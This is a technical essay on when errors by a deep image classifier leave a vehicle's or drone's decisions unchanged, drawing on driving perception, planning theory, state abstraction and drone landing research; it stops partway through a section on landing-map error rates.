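# When can a decision be insulated from the errors of a deep classifier?

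## Two layers: a classifier that names things and a module that acts

Many machines that act on camera images split the job between two parts. A deep classifier, which is a neural network with many layers, names what is in an image, such as "van", "pedestrian" or "digit 7". A decision module takes the name and picks an action, such as braking, changing course or paying out money. Classifiers sometimes give the wrong name. If the wrong name leads to the same action as the right one would have, the error does no damage and the system is said to have insulation.

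Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, made some mostly comic naming errors. Niedermeyer (2019), in *Tesla Autopilot Thinks Everything Is A Minivan*, reviewed videos of the system's recognition output. The system had five names for vehicles (car, minivan, light truck, truck and bus), and it often labeled crossovers as minivans. It also gave that label to a Jeep Wrangler, a Mini Cooper, a pickup truck and a Ford Mustang. Niedermeyer suspected that Tesla's training images had a class for minivans but none for crossovers, which would explain the errors on crossovers but probably not the one on the Mustang. The labels also flickered, and two cameras sometimes gave the same vehicle different names.

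Confusing a crossover with a minivan seems to matter very little for a car that only has to keep its distance from whatever is ahead, because the two are about the same size and need about the same gap. Niedermeyer conceded that sorting vehicles is "not necessarily a core safety function". But the videos, which came from a hacker, greentheonly, cannot settle the point because they show only the labels that the recognition software produced. They don't show whether the planning software received the label "minivan" or what it did with it.

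### From an image to an action

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a function F that takes an image x and returns a list of scores, one for each label. A final step, softmax, makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. The classifier then outputs the label with the highest score, in symbols arg maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ. Suppose a picture of a delivery vehicle gets 0.48 for "van", 0.41 for "car", 0.08 for "bus" and 0.03 for "tree". The classifier outputs "van", and the information that "car" came close is lost unless the engineers arrange to pass it on.

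The effect of a classification error depends on how far the decision module assumes that the classifier is correct. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a perception component classifies objects and a control component computes a path and the commands to follow it. If the perception component passes on only the likeliest class, the control component acts as if that class were correct. Proofs that a controller is safe often make the same assumption, but Badithela and colleagues point out that it may not hold in most real systems.

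In their worked example, a car drives towards a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop just short of that stretch. Otherwise it must not stop there.

The classifier in this example has three fine labels, which are the most specific names it gives, but the car has only two possible actions. A coarse category is a group of fine labels that call for the same action in a given situation. "Other object" and "empty" both call for driving on, so they form one coarse category, and "pedestrian" forms another. Mistaking a dustbin for an empty sidewalk is therefore a within-category error, while mistaking a pedestrian for a dustbin is a cross-category error because it crosses the category boundary, the line between labels that call for different actions.

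Where that line falls depends on the action, and it need not match differences in appearance. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, worked it out for German traffic law. They listed everything the law requires of a car towards each kind of object, then merged the objects whose lists were identical. That left 39 legal categories, not counting the different kinds of traffic sign. Grouping by required behaviour can put a tree and a wall together, though they are easy to tell apart by eye. They give the example that mistaking a tree for a pole may be of no consequence, while mistaking a person for a pole may be critical.

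Groupings by meaning are more common in machine learning, but they can mislead here. Ma and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures whose ten labels fall into animals and vehicles. This grouping puts ships and airplanes in the same coarse class, which is reasonable for sorting photographs, but a harbour pilot would want to distinguish them.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that a system is safe enough to use, suggests that developers could merge two similar categories if a detector often confuses them and the confusion is acceptable. Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* describes a similar grouping on Tesla's driver screen, where one of the seven vehicle types is "minivans/SUVs". Confusion between minivans and SUVs can't appear on such a screen, but whether it is harmless depends on what the car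 does with each.

To see which confusions a classifier actually makes, engineers use a confusion matrix, a table that counts, for each true label, how often the classifier gave each label. Suppose a test of the sidewalk car used 100 scenes of each kind, with these invented results:

| True label | Output "pedestrian" | Output "other object" | Output "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 92 | 6 | 2 |
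| Other object | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Empty | 1 | 4 | 95 |

The classifier is wrong in 33 of 300 cases, but its 89% accuracy doesn't show which errors would change the car's action. In 19 of the 33, it confuses "other object" with "empty", and a car acting on a single look would correctly drive on in either case. The other 14 errors would change the action. The car would pass a pedestrian it should have stopped for in eight cases and stop when there was no pedestrian in six.

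Errors of this kind arise by accident, but others are caused deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In one setting that Ma and colleagues tested, the attacker may change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which a person would be unlikely to notice. The classifier might then label a photograph of a ship "airplane". To change what a machine does, and not just what it calls things, an attacker has to change the label to one in a different category.

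### A wrong name and a missed object

In the sidewalk example, "empty" is one of the labels, so a missed pedestrian appears in the table like any other mistake. Most vision systems on vehicles are instead detectors, which have to find each object, usually by drawing a box around it, before naming it. A detector can therefore fail by missing an object, without misnaming anything.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit for diagnosing detectors, defines the distinction precisely. It measures how well a predicted box fits a real object's box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If that ratio is at least 0.5 but the class is wrong, TIDE counts a classification error, meaning that the detector found the object but misnamed it. It counts an object as missed if the detector failed to find it and no classification or location error already accounts for it.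 Poorly placed boxes, duplicate boxes and boxes drawn around background are separate error types.

The difference matters for insulation because the decision module can still respond to a misnamed object. If the detector labels a car "minivan", the vehicle behind still has the car's position and can brake for it, but if the detector misses the car, the decision module has nothing to brake for, however sensible its categories are. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) built this ranking of errors into a scoring rule for driving data. Their labels form a hierarchy in which "child" and "adult" both sit under "pedestrian", and the rule penalizes a detector less for calling a child an adult than for calling the child a car. They argue that missing the child altogether is worse than calling the child an adult.

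One sensor can also be better for finding objects and another for naming them. Peri and colleagues report that detectors using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, located objects accurately and missed few, but were poor at naming the rare ones. Camera-based detectors were better at names and worse at positions. Peri and colleagues also argue that fine labels such as "child" and "stroller" are useful for planning a car's motion. They treat confusing a child with an adult as the milder mistake, but not as a harmless one.

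The separation is still standard. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, list wrong classes and missed objects as different failures, then try to predict which of a detector's boxes are wrong without access to the right answers. Adding the network's internal features to its ordinary outputs improved the prediction of misplaced boxes, duplicates and false alarms in all 16 test conditions, but improved the prediction of wrong class names in only two. Since internal features, at least with this method, seldom help to predict wrong names, a design in which a wrong name would not matter has some appeal.

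### The argument for insulation

The case for such a design has three premises:

1. The decision module reads only the coarse category.
2. The classifier's errors stay inside coarse categories.
3. The fine label reaches the action by no other path.

If all three hold, the classifier's errors leave the action unchanged.

Take a van that the classifier calls a car, on a road where both belong to the category "vehicle to follow at a distance". The error has stayed inside the category, so the decision module receives the same input as it would have received with the right label. Nothing else carries the word "car" to the brakes or the steering. The action has to come out the same. (The exact condition under which a wrong label leaves the action unchanged can be put more formally, but this is the idea.)

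The conclusion no longer follows if any one premise is removed. A decision module that uses the label "van" directly might leave a longer gap for vans. A classifier that labels the van a road sign puts it in a category with quite different rules. Even if the module that chooses the following distance ignores fine labels, a separate component that predicts how other vehicles will move may use them, and its predictions also affect what the car does.

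The premises need different kinds of evidence. Someone with the system's design can check what the decision module reads and where else the fine label goes. Whether errors stay inside categories depends on the classifier and the images it receives, so only testing can address it, and only for images like those in the test. A designer can realistically hope that cross-category errors are rare, but not that they never occur.

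Insulation also means only that the module takes the same action it would have taken with the right label, and that action may still be bad. For example, a self-driving car that follows every vehicle too closely will do so whether or not it mistakes a van for a car.

Many researchers share the intuition behind the argument, but they have stated it more often than they have tested it. Ma and colleagues write that confusing a bus with a pickup truck has "very little impact" on driving, but their experiments used datasets of small images and involved no vehicle or decision module. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that their categories rest on argument and still need to be validated for the driving task. They add that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse, a difference that a plain list of categories doesn't capture.

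### How well the picture fits a modern car

For more than two decades, most self-driving research used separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, which is roughly the arrangement the argument assumes. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the kind of record these modules exchanged. A programmer decided what to store about each vehicle, which might include its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. An engineer can then ask which of these fields the planner reads.

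Tesla has since abandoned this two-layer arrangement. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025), a talk by the company's head of AI, describes one large network that takes in camera video and outputs the next driving action, with no explicit step that perceives vehicles. The network can still produce labelled objects on request, but these are "auxiliary". The minivan labels of 2019 therefore don't show how a Tesla decides today, and the argument hardly applies to a system that chooses actions without first labelling objects.

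Elluswamy also complains that the old interface between perception and planning was "very lossy" and could drop critical information. Insulation depends on this kind of loss. An interface that discards the difference between a van and a car protects the planner from mistakes about that difference, but it also removes information the planner could have used. Whether the protection is worth the loss depends on how often the detail matters and how often the classifier gets it wrong.

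Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has kept separate components but increased the information that passes between them. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the components exchange named objects and their attributes as well as learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers whose meaning is set during training. An embedding gives the planner far more than a coarse category, and it could also pass on a confusion between van and car. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes another safeguard, a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This design also has two layers, but one proposes paths and the other checks them. The check could stop a dangerous path that began with a wrong label, but it would not make wrong labels harmless in general.

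Self-driving companies have not settled on one design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building systems that turn sensor data directly into steering, while Waymo says the pure form of that approach does not meet its safety standard. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo is urging everyone to adopt favour Waymo. Understanding AI suggests that the designs may differ less than either side admits.

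For a road vehicle, the hardest premise to satisfy is that the fine label has no other path to the action, since so many of the vehicle's components use detailed information about the same object. A drone looking for somewhere to land may need only "safe" and "unsafe", but it then depends heavily on errors staying inside those categories, and a still pond can look much like a flat roof. For a cheque reader, the difficult premise is that the decision depends only on a coarse category, since every digit changes the sum to be paid and there is hardly anything coarser to read.

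## The exact condition under which a wrong label leaves the action unchanged

The argument for insulation fits into a short formula. Let y be an object's true label and ŷ the label that the classifier reports. Let c be the rule that puts each fine label into a coarse category, and let z stand for everything else the decision module uses, such as the car's speed and its distance from the object. The module then chooses

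action = f(c(ŷ), z)

where f is whatever procedure turns those inputs into an action. Given the right label, it would have chosen f(c(y), z). If ŷ and y belong to the same category, f receives the same inputs in both cases and has to return the same action.

A cross-category error gives f a different input, but the output may still be the same. For example, a car waiting at a red light stays where it is whether the classifier calls the object in front of it a van or a pedestrian. So if designers fix the categories in advance, only cross-category errors can change the action, and even those may leave it unchanged.

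The condition becomes exact once the categories depend on the situation. Two labels belong to the same category in situation z if the module would pick the same action for both, and c_z(y) denotes the category of label y. If the true label is y, a wrong label ŷ leaves the action unchanged exactly when c_z(ŷ) = c_z(y). This is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it, but experiments can show which labels share a category in which situations and how often a real classifier's errors cross from one category to another.

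The formula also assumes that z is the same in both cases. Suppose a system judged distance partly from the usual size of a van. A wrong label would then also change the estimated distance, so the action could change even though the category did not.

Safety engineers use a similar test. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which traces how perception errors lead to failures of the whole vehicle, counts an error as safety-relevant if and only if it changes the planner's safety decision, so that the car either makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one. A false alarm in the next lane, outside the car's path, may cause neither. This test is narrower than the formula, because a wrong label that made the car slow gently for no reason would change the action but not count as safety-relevant.

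### The categories change with the manoeuvre

If a classifier calls a bus a car, whether the error matters depends on what the vehicle behind is about to do. *Following trucks and buses*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), reminds drivers behind a truck or bus of the 2-second rule and tells them to leave 4 seconds in wet weather. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), the gap is 28 metres in the dry and 56 in the wet. It depends on speed and weather, both part of z, and a module that applied only this rule would keep the same distance from a bus as from a car.

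Buses and cars aren't quite interchangeable even for following. NZTA also advises staying far enough behind a bus for its driver to see you in the side mirrors, because large vehicles have large blind spots. A careful designer might therefore separate the two here as well.

The case for separating trucks and buses from cars is much stronger for overtaking. Passing a truck or bus takes several seconds longer than passing a car, according to NZTA. If a bus is 12 metres long, a car is 4.5 metres long, and the overtaking vehicle is 3 metres per second faster than either, the bus's extra length adds about 2.5 seconds. At 25 metres per second, the overtaking vehicle travels more than 60 metres in that time, on the wrong side of the road. A module that mistook the bus for a car could therefore start overtaking without enough room to finish.

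Under *Using the road (159 to 203)* in Britain's Highway Code, a driver should leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and at least 2 metres when passing a horse rider, at under 10 mph. A car can treat the two alike while waiting behind them, but it has to distinguish them once it pulls out. Drivers must also not overtake between the kerb and a bus at a stop, so a bus and a lorry of the same size can require different behaviour when both are stationary.

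In the bus stop example, a measurement could replace the label for some purposes. A car that measured the length of the vehicle ahead with lidar could work out how long overtaking would take without knowing that the vehicle is a bus. But it couldn't tell from the length that passengers may be stepping off.

A single grouping for every situation has to separate two labels if any situation requires separating them. Considering more situations can therefore split categories but never merge them. Mori and colleagues derived such a grouping, with 39 legal categories, from German traffic law. They judged that most confusions between those categories lead directly to a breach of the rules. They also looked for cases in which a car could safely fall back on a stricter category when in doubt. They found four candidates but rejected two, because misjudging a motorway or a built-up area would lead to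 a badly wrong speed.

The drawback of a fixed grouping is that it counts some harmless errors as serious. For example, a confusion between classes that matters only for overtaking is still a cross-category error on a road where nobody can overtake.

The lines can also move without any change to the classifier or the road. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that whether a perception error is critical generally depends on the driving software that receives it. If engineers measure errors by their effect on that software, they have to recompute the measurements after even a minor update to it.

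### Counting the errors that change the action

Suppose a classifier looks at 1,000 objects and mislabels 100 of them. These invented counts divide the errors by kind:

| Kind of error | Number | Changes the action when following? | Changes the action when overtaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small vehicle for another, such as a van for a car | 40 | No | No |
| A large vehicle for a small one, or the reverse | 40 | No | Yes |
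| A vehicle for something else, such as a van for a road sign | 20 | Yes | Yes |

For a car that is only following, all vehicles form one category. Eighty of the 100 errors mistake one kind of vehicle for another, and the other 20 confuse a vehicle with something else. The classifier gets 10% of the labels wrong, but these errors change the car's action in only 2% of cases.

For overtaking, the designer has to split vehicles into large and small, and 60 errors now cross a boundary. The same classifier, with the same 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 objects, changes the action in 6% of cases. In general,

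share of actions changed = share of labels wrong × share of those errors that cross a boundary

which gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 for following and 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 for overtaking. A classifier's accuracy supplies only the first factor. The second depends on the classifier's habits and on the designer's categories together.

The calculation assumes that every boundary matters in the situation at hand, so it would overcount if some of the cars were waiting at red lights. It also weights every changed action equally. Braking for a road sign mistaken for a van and failing to brake for a pedestrian would each add one to the total, although the first error overestimates the danger and the second underestimates it.

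### An unchanged action can still be a bad one

A designer could reduce the 6% to zero by putting every label into a single category, because no error could then change the category. But the car would then treat pedestrians and road signs the same way.

An action can be insulated from classifier errors and still be bad because a category is badly drawn. Suppose a module groups horse riders with cyclists and passes both at 1.5 metres. If the classifier calls a horse rider a cyclist, the action doesn't change. But with either label, the car passes the horse at least half a metre too close under The Highway Code.

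Merging two labels can only lower the rate of changed actions, whether or not the merger is sensible, so a low rate can't justify the merger. The designer needs an outside standard for what each object requires. Mori and colleagues used traffic law, which the people who built the decision module didn't write.

### Planners that weigh probabilities

The formula so far assumes that the classifier outputs a single label, but many planners instead receive probabilities and choose the action with the best expected result. In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) worked out which perception errors are harmless for such a planner.

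Such a planner has a utility U(s, a), which measures how good action a would be in state s. For each action, it averages the utility over the states it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities p(s), and it picks the action with the highest average. The difference in utility between the best action a* and an alternative a in state s is ΔU(s) = U(s, a*) − U(s, a). Li and Yang call the probability-weighted average of this difference the preference score. The planner keeps choosing a* as long as the score stays positive for every alternative.

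Now let perception supply the wrong probabilities, q instead of p. The error is the difference Δμ = q − p, and it changes the preference score by

Δξ = ⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩

where the angle brackets mean "multiply the two state by state and add up". Li and Yang split the error into two parts:

- The planning-critical part is (⟨Δμ, ΔU⟩ / ⟨ΔU, ΔU⟩) × ΔU. It has the same pattern across states as ΔU, and it accounts for the whole change in the score.
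- The planning-invariant part is the remainder. Multiplied by ΔU and added up, it comes to exactly zero, so it has no effect on the choice.

In their example, a car 2 metres wide is in the middle of a road 6 metres wide, with a traffic cone somewhere on a line across the road ahead. The cone is actually 2 to 3 metres left of centre, but perception places it 0 to 1 metre left of centre, in the car's path. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise, while braking hard always has a utility of −5. So ΔU, the advantage of driving on, is +5 if the cone is outside the car's path and −5 if it is inside.

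The whole error has a squared size of 2, and its critical part has a squared size of two thirds. By this measure, one third of the error is critical and the other two thirds are invariant. The critical third is still enough to move the preference score from +5 to −5, so the car brakes hard for a cone that it would have passed safely.

The size of an error in metres has little to do with how much of it is planning-critical. If perception in the example had put the cone at the far right edge of the road, between 2 and 3 metres right of centre, the error would be 5 metres instead of 2. Driving on would still be safe, and the planning-critical part of the error would be zero.

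The same algebra gives a stricter condition for probabilities over labels than for single labels. In the earlier example, a car must stop for a pedestrian on the sidewalk and otherwise drive on. Suppose the advantage of driving on is +5 if the sidewalk is empty, +1 if some other object is there and −20 if a pedestrian is. If the right probabilities are 90% empty and 10% pedestrian, the preference score is 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 and the car drives on. If the classifier wrongly moves the 90% from "empty" to "other object", the score is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 and the car stops.

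For a planner that weighs probabilities, two labels are fully interchangeable only if the difference in utility between any two actions is the same under both. If the labels only share a best action, confusing them can still change the planner's choice. A designer can avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities within each category before passing them to the planner, and giving the planner one utility per category.

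Li and Yang also warn against judging a perception error by how much it changes the car's movement. In one of their illustrations, a false cone makes the car take a long detour, a large change with modest consequences. In another, an error moves the car slightly to the right and it hits a real cone. In one of their tests on real road data, a detector reported a vehicle that wasn't there. The planned path barely changed, because the car was already moving slowly and braking. But the jerk, the rate at which the braking changed, went from −0.72 to −76.4 metres per second cubed, when the usual limit is about −1.

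If a wrong label leaves the action exactly the same, the consequences are also the same. But even a small change in the action can change the consequences, so "the car hardly reacted" is weak evidence that a wrong label was harmless.

To test their measure, Li and Yang asked ten drivers to compare pairs of road scenes and say which contained the worse perception error. The drivers sided with Li and Yang's measure in 82% of the cases where it disagreed with a standard detection score, and in 61% of the cases where it disagreed with a measure based on changes in the planned path. When Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 rounds, the standard score tended to keep rising, but the effect on planning did not improve much after the seventh round.

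These results concern perception errors in general more than wrong labels. Li and Yang deliberately added false vehicles, missed vehicles, and errors in position, heading, speed and size, but no wrong classes. They also note that each score holds only for the planner that produced it.

### Planners that look ahead

The idea of ignoring differences that don't affect the decision is older than deep classifiers. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards, call it state abstraction. It treats different situations as one to make a problem smaller. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) brought the existing versions into one framework in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a sequence of decisions, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new situation.

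*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarizes the framework. The framework has five ways to group situations, which differ in how much the members of a group must share. The most permissive requires only that they share a best action, which is how this account defines a coarse category. It is also the only one of the five with which a program that plans using only the groups can arrive at a policy worse than the best one. The other four are safe, including one that requires the members to share both the best action and its value.

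For example, suppose a car can pull into a lane behind a bus or into one behind another car. In either lane, it should then keep a 2-second gap, so the two situations share a best action. But the bus will soon stop to let passengers off, so the choice of lane matters more. A planner given only the label "vehicle to follow" for both lanes can keep the right gap, but the label is too coarse to give it a reason to prefer one lane.

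Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, proposed that a program can ignore a detail in a given situation if a single action is best whatever the detail is. They tested this condition on a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger in a grid of 25 squares and drive to one of four destinations. When the passenger was waiting in one corner, the destination was irrelevant on every square. Once the passenger was on board, the destination mattered everywhere except on four squares where the layout made driving north a best move for any destination.

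Jong and Stone gave the same warning about planning, and they also noticed a problem with removing details one at a time. If a program receives the same important fact twice, it can ignore either copy but not both. For example, if two cameras report the same label, one camera's label could appear irrelevant in a test only because the other camera supplies the same information.

Exact grouping is hard to apply in many settings because no two situations are exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies groups whose members are only similar, and the conditions under which behaviour stays close to the best possible. Road categories are surely approximate in this way, since no van is exactly like a car.

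### An experiment where the relevant details are known

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) directly tests whether the location of an error matters more than its size, though in world models rather than classifiers. A world model predicts how the surroundings will change after each possible move, so that a planner can simulate moves before making one.

The world is a grid of 8 by 8 squares. An agent has to pick up a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe things that have no effect: a colour, a switch that flips at every step and two wandering objects. The planner scores predicted futures using only the first six.

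Wang and colleagues proved three propositions about this setup:

1. If two models make the same predictions about the relevant numbers, the agent behaves identically with either, however wrong they are about the rest.
2. Total prediction error can't settle which model is better for planning. Two models can have almost the same total error and very different results, up to a limit set by how well an agent could do with a fixed list of moves.
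3. An error too small to move a prediction into a different grid square has no effect, because the planner rounds positions to whole squares.

The first applies the insulation argument to predictions instead of labels. In the third, a grid square serves as a coarse category, so an error can change the action only if it crosses the square's edge.

For the experiment, they built 48 models by adding controlled amounts of noise to the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and trained seven more on data. They then compared how well total error and error on the relevant numbers alone ranked all 55 models by planning success. The rank correlation is −1 if the model with less error always does better and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. It was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers alone.

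Two models had nearly the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The first had all its added noise on irrelevant numbers, and the agent reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as with a perfect model. The second had most of its error on relevant numbers, and the agent reached the goal 37% of the time. As relevant noise increased, success stayed at 97% until the noise added at each step reached about a tenth of a square, then fell to 85% at a fifth and 46% at three tenths. The noise builds up as the planner predicts further ahead, so even a small error per step can eventually move the prediction into another square.

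They also kept the world the same but changed the task so that the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. A model that was often wrong about the colour had succeeded 97% of the time on the first task, but succeeded only 82% of the time on the new one. Its error was the same in both tasks, but mattered only in the second. A model that was wrong about the flipping switch stayed at 97%, though its total error was slightly larger.

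The propositions carry over to an image classifier on a road if the planner uses only the decision-relevant information. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions depend on this information "by definition", and they built a planner that couldn't use anything else. Real planners may have learned to use features that merely correlate with irrelevant ones, in which case, Wang and colleagues write, the first proposition holds only approximately.

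They also knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the world. When they tried to estimate relevance from data, the method put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant numbers, and the resulting measure did no better than total error. Adding one irrelevant number to the list weakened the correlation among the 48 noise models from −0.98 to −0.45. A road designer has no such list and has to argue for one from traffic rules or tests.

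The seven trained models are the closest thing in the study to a real classifier, and neither measure ranked them reliably. The one with the smallest relevant error reached the goal only 4% of the time. Another model, trained on random moves, had small average errors on every number but never reached the goal. Its training data had so few examples of the agent picking up the key that it never learned what happens next. In the same way, an average over many objects could hide a classifier's failure on a rare but important one.

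Finally, the main result comes from 48 models in which the researchers chose where the noise fell, whereas no one chooses where a deep classifier makes its mistakes. The gridworld shows that errors confined to irrelevant differences would be harmless, but it has no images, so it can't show how often a misclassified van is labeled a car.

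## How many categories a decision needs: drones and cheques

The gridworld agent could ignore half the numbers describing its world because Wang and colleagues designed the task that way. In most real tasks, an agent can ignore less. The first premise of the insulation argument is that the decision module reads only the coarse category. This premise is easiest to meet when a machine has many labels and few possible actions. A drone looking for somewhere to land is close to this case, while a machine that pays out cheques is at the other extreme.

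### Steering along a forest trail

A drone following a path through a forest can need only to choose between left, right and straight on. Giusti, Guzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Visual Perception of Forest Trails*, trained a classifier to make that choice from a camera image. It was about as accurate as people who took the same test, and in early trials it guided a four-rotor drone along trails it had not seen before.

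*A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs* (2024) explains that the label is "go straight" if the camera's direction is within 15 degrees of the trail's, and "turn left" or "turn right" otherwise.

This decision has very few outcomes, but it is not insulated from the classifier's errors. Each of the three labels calls for a different action, so every wrong label is a cross-category error. A decision can be insulated only if there are more labels than actions, so that some labels lead to the same action.

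The labels hide some detail. A trail 2 degrees to the right and one 12 degrees to the right both get "go straight", so the classifier doesn't have to measure the angle exactly. Some mistakes are also worse than others. If the trail runs 16 degrees to the right and the label is "go straight", the drone can correct its course at the next image, but if the label is "turn left", the drone turns toward the trees.

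The drone might not act on the winning label alone, though. According to *Autonomous Trail Following using a Pre-trained Deep Neural Network*, Giusti and colleagues' method sorts each image into one of the three classes and then uses the whole distribution of scores. *Learning Transferable UAV for Forest Visual Perception* (2018) describes a similar controller, which turns three probabilities into one value and steers right if that value is positive and left if negative.

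Suppose that value is the probability of "turn right" minus the probability of "turn left". An image with scores of 0.05 for left, 0.55 for straight and 0.40 for right gives +0.35, so the drone steers right, although the winning label is "go straight". Swapping the left and right scores would make the drone steer left without changing the winning label. As with the planners that weigh probabilities, an error in the scores can change the action even when the top label is correct.

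The later paper *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks* (2017) increased the categories from three to six, to cover the drone's position across the trail as well as the direction it faces. A drone can point straight along a trail while flying at its very edge, and a label for direction alone can't show that. Training also made the network's scores less confident, which gave steadier control. With very confident scores, a small change in the image can swing the steering from one side to the other.

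A new task can also require new labels. The trail drones were meant to help find lost people, but the labels "left", "right" and "straight" don't help them recognise humans. Davide Scaramuzza, one of the researchers, said in NCCR Robotics' *Drones learn to follow forest trails in search of lost people* (2020) that teaching them to do so was the next step.

A drone can sometimes fly safely without classifying obstacles. The planner in *SCORE* (2026) works from clearance, the distance to the nearest obstacle. *SCORE* measures how far the predicted clearance exceeds the true clearance in a set of test scenes, and the planner then treats every obstacle as larger by a margin based on those errors. With 99 measured errors and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. A classifier that mistook a branch for a wire would not affect such a planner. The planner would still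 depend on its distance measurements, and the guarantee on its failure rate covers only obstacles the sensors can detect.

### Deciding where a drone may land

Emergency landing involves more categories to group, because a drone that loses its navigation over a city has to choose a spot from many kinds of ground. Most of the systems described here use semantic segmentation, in which a network gives every pixel of an image a label such as "road" or "tree". A second step turns the labels into a map of where the drone may land.

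Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, worked out what such a map should forbid. (A UAV, or uncrewed aerial vehicle, is a drone.) They studied a 7-kilogram drone, about a metre across, that carries emergency equipment such as defibrillators. If it fell, it would hit the ground at about 175 km/h. They rated possible outcomes from 1, for no effect, to 5, for several deaths. They gave a 2 to hitting a parked vehicle, a 3 to hitting a building or power line, a 4 to injuring people on the ground, and a 5 to causing a road accident.

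A parachute lowers the rating for people on the ground from 4 to 2, but a drone that drifts down onto a busy road can still cause a fatal crash. Guerin and colleagues concluded that a landing system should avoid roads above all else. Some earlier researchers had treated roads as good landing sites because they are flat, while others had tried to keep away from them. Like the traffic law that Mori and colleagues used, a hazard analysis gives designers a reason for their categories that doesn't come from the classifier.

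The same three researchers then built a landing system on these principles. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, used UAVid, a collection of city images from drones flying at about 50 metres. Every pixel has one of eight labels, which the system sorts into two groups:

| Label | Group | Hazard score |
|---|---|---|
| Low vegetation | Allowed | 0 |
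| Human | Allowed | 1 |
| Background (anything not in the other seven classes) | Allowed | 2 |
| Tree | Allowed | 3 |
| Road, building, parked car, moving car | Forbidden | None |

"Human" is in the allowed group only because the drone comes down under a parachute. For a drone without one, "human" would have to be in the forbidden group.

Mistaking grass for other low plants is harmless here, since both have the label "low vegetation". Mistaking a tree for low vegetation, or a parked car for a moving one, is a within-category error. But mistaking a road for a pavement is dangerous, because pavement has no label of its own and counts as background, so the map would mark the road as a place to land.

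UAVid doesn't distinguish busy roads from quiet ones, so the system forbids landing on any road. This rules out some good landing spots, but it also keeps the system from misjudging how busy a road is.

### The fine label comes back in the ranking

The system usually finds several allowed spots and has to choose one. For this it goes back to the fine labels. It gives each spot a hazard value, half of which comes from the ground and half from the distance to the nearest forbidden pixel:

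hazard = ½ × ground score + ½ × closeness score

The ground score is the average hazard score of the pixels in the spot, divided by 3 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The closeness score is 1 if forbidden ground is 2 metres away and falls steadily to 0 at 6 metres.

Suppose spots A and B are both covered in low vegetation. A is 4 metres from a road and B is 6 metres from it. A's hazard is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's is 0, so the drone should choose B. If the classifier mislabels B's vegetation as "tree", B's calculated hazard rises to 0.5 and the drone chooses A.

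The error stayed inside the allowed group, but it changed the action. It probably did little harm, because both spots were safe. The system uses only the coarse category to decide where the drone may land, but then uses the fine label to choose the spot.

A designer could restore the first premise by ranking spots on distance alone. But the drone might then choose a tree instead of a lawn. The researchers gave trees the worst score of any allowed ground because nobody can see from above what is under them.

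### How often the landing map is wrong

Guerin and colleagues first gave the rest of their system the correct labels, and it made no errors. Any danger in their tests therefore came from the classifier.

Errors were common with the classifier's own labels. A monitor rechecks each proposed spot at full resolution. On 70 test images, it rejected 82% of the unsafe spots and 10.5% of the safe ones, and 81% of its rejections were correct. These figures imply that about 36% of the proposed spots contained some forbidden ground, and that about 10% of the spots that passed the monitor still did. A spot counts as unsafe even if it has only a small patch of road at its edge.

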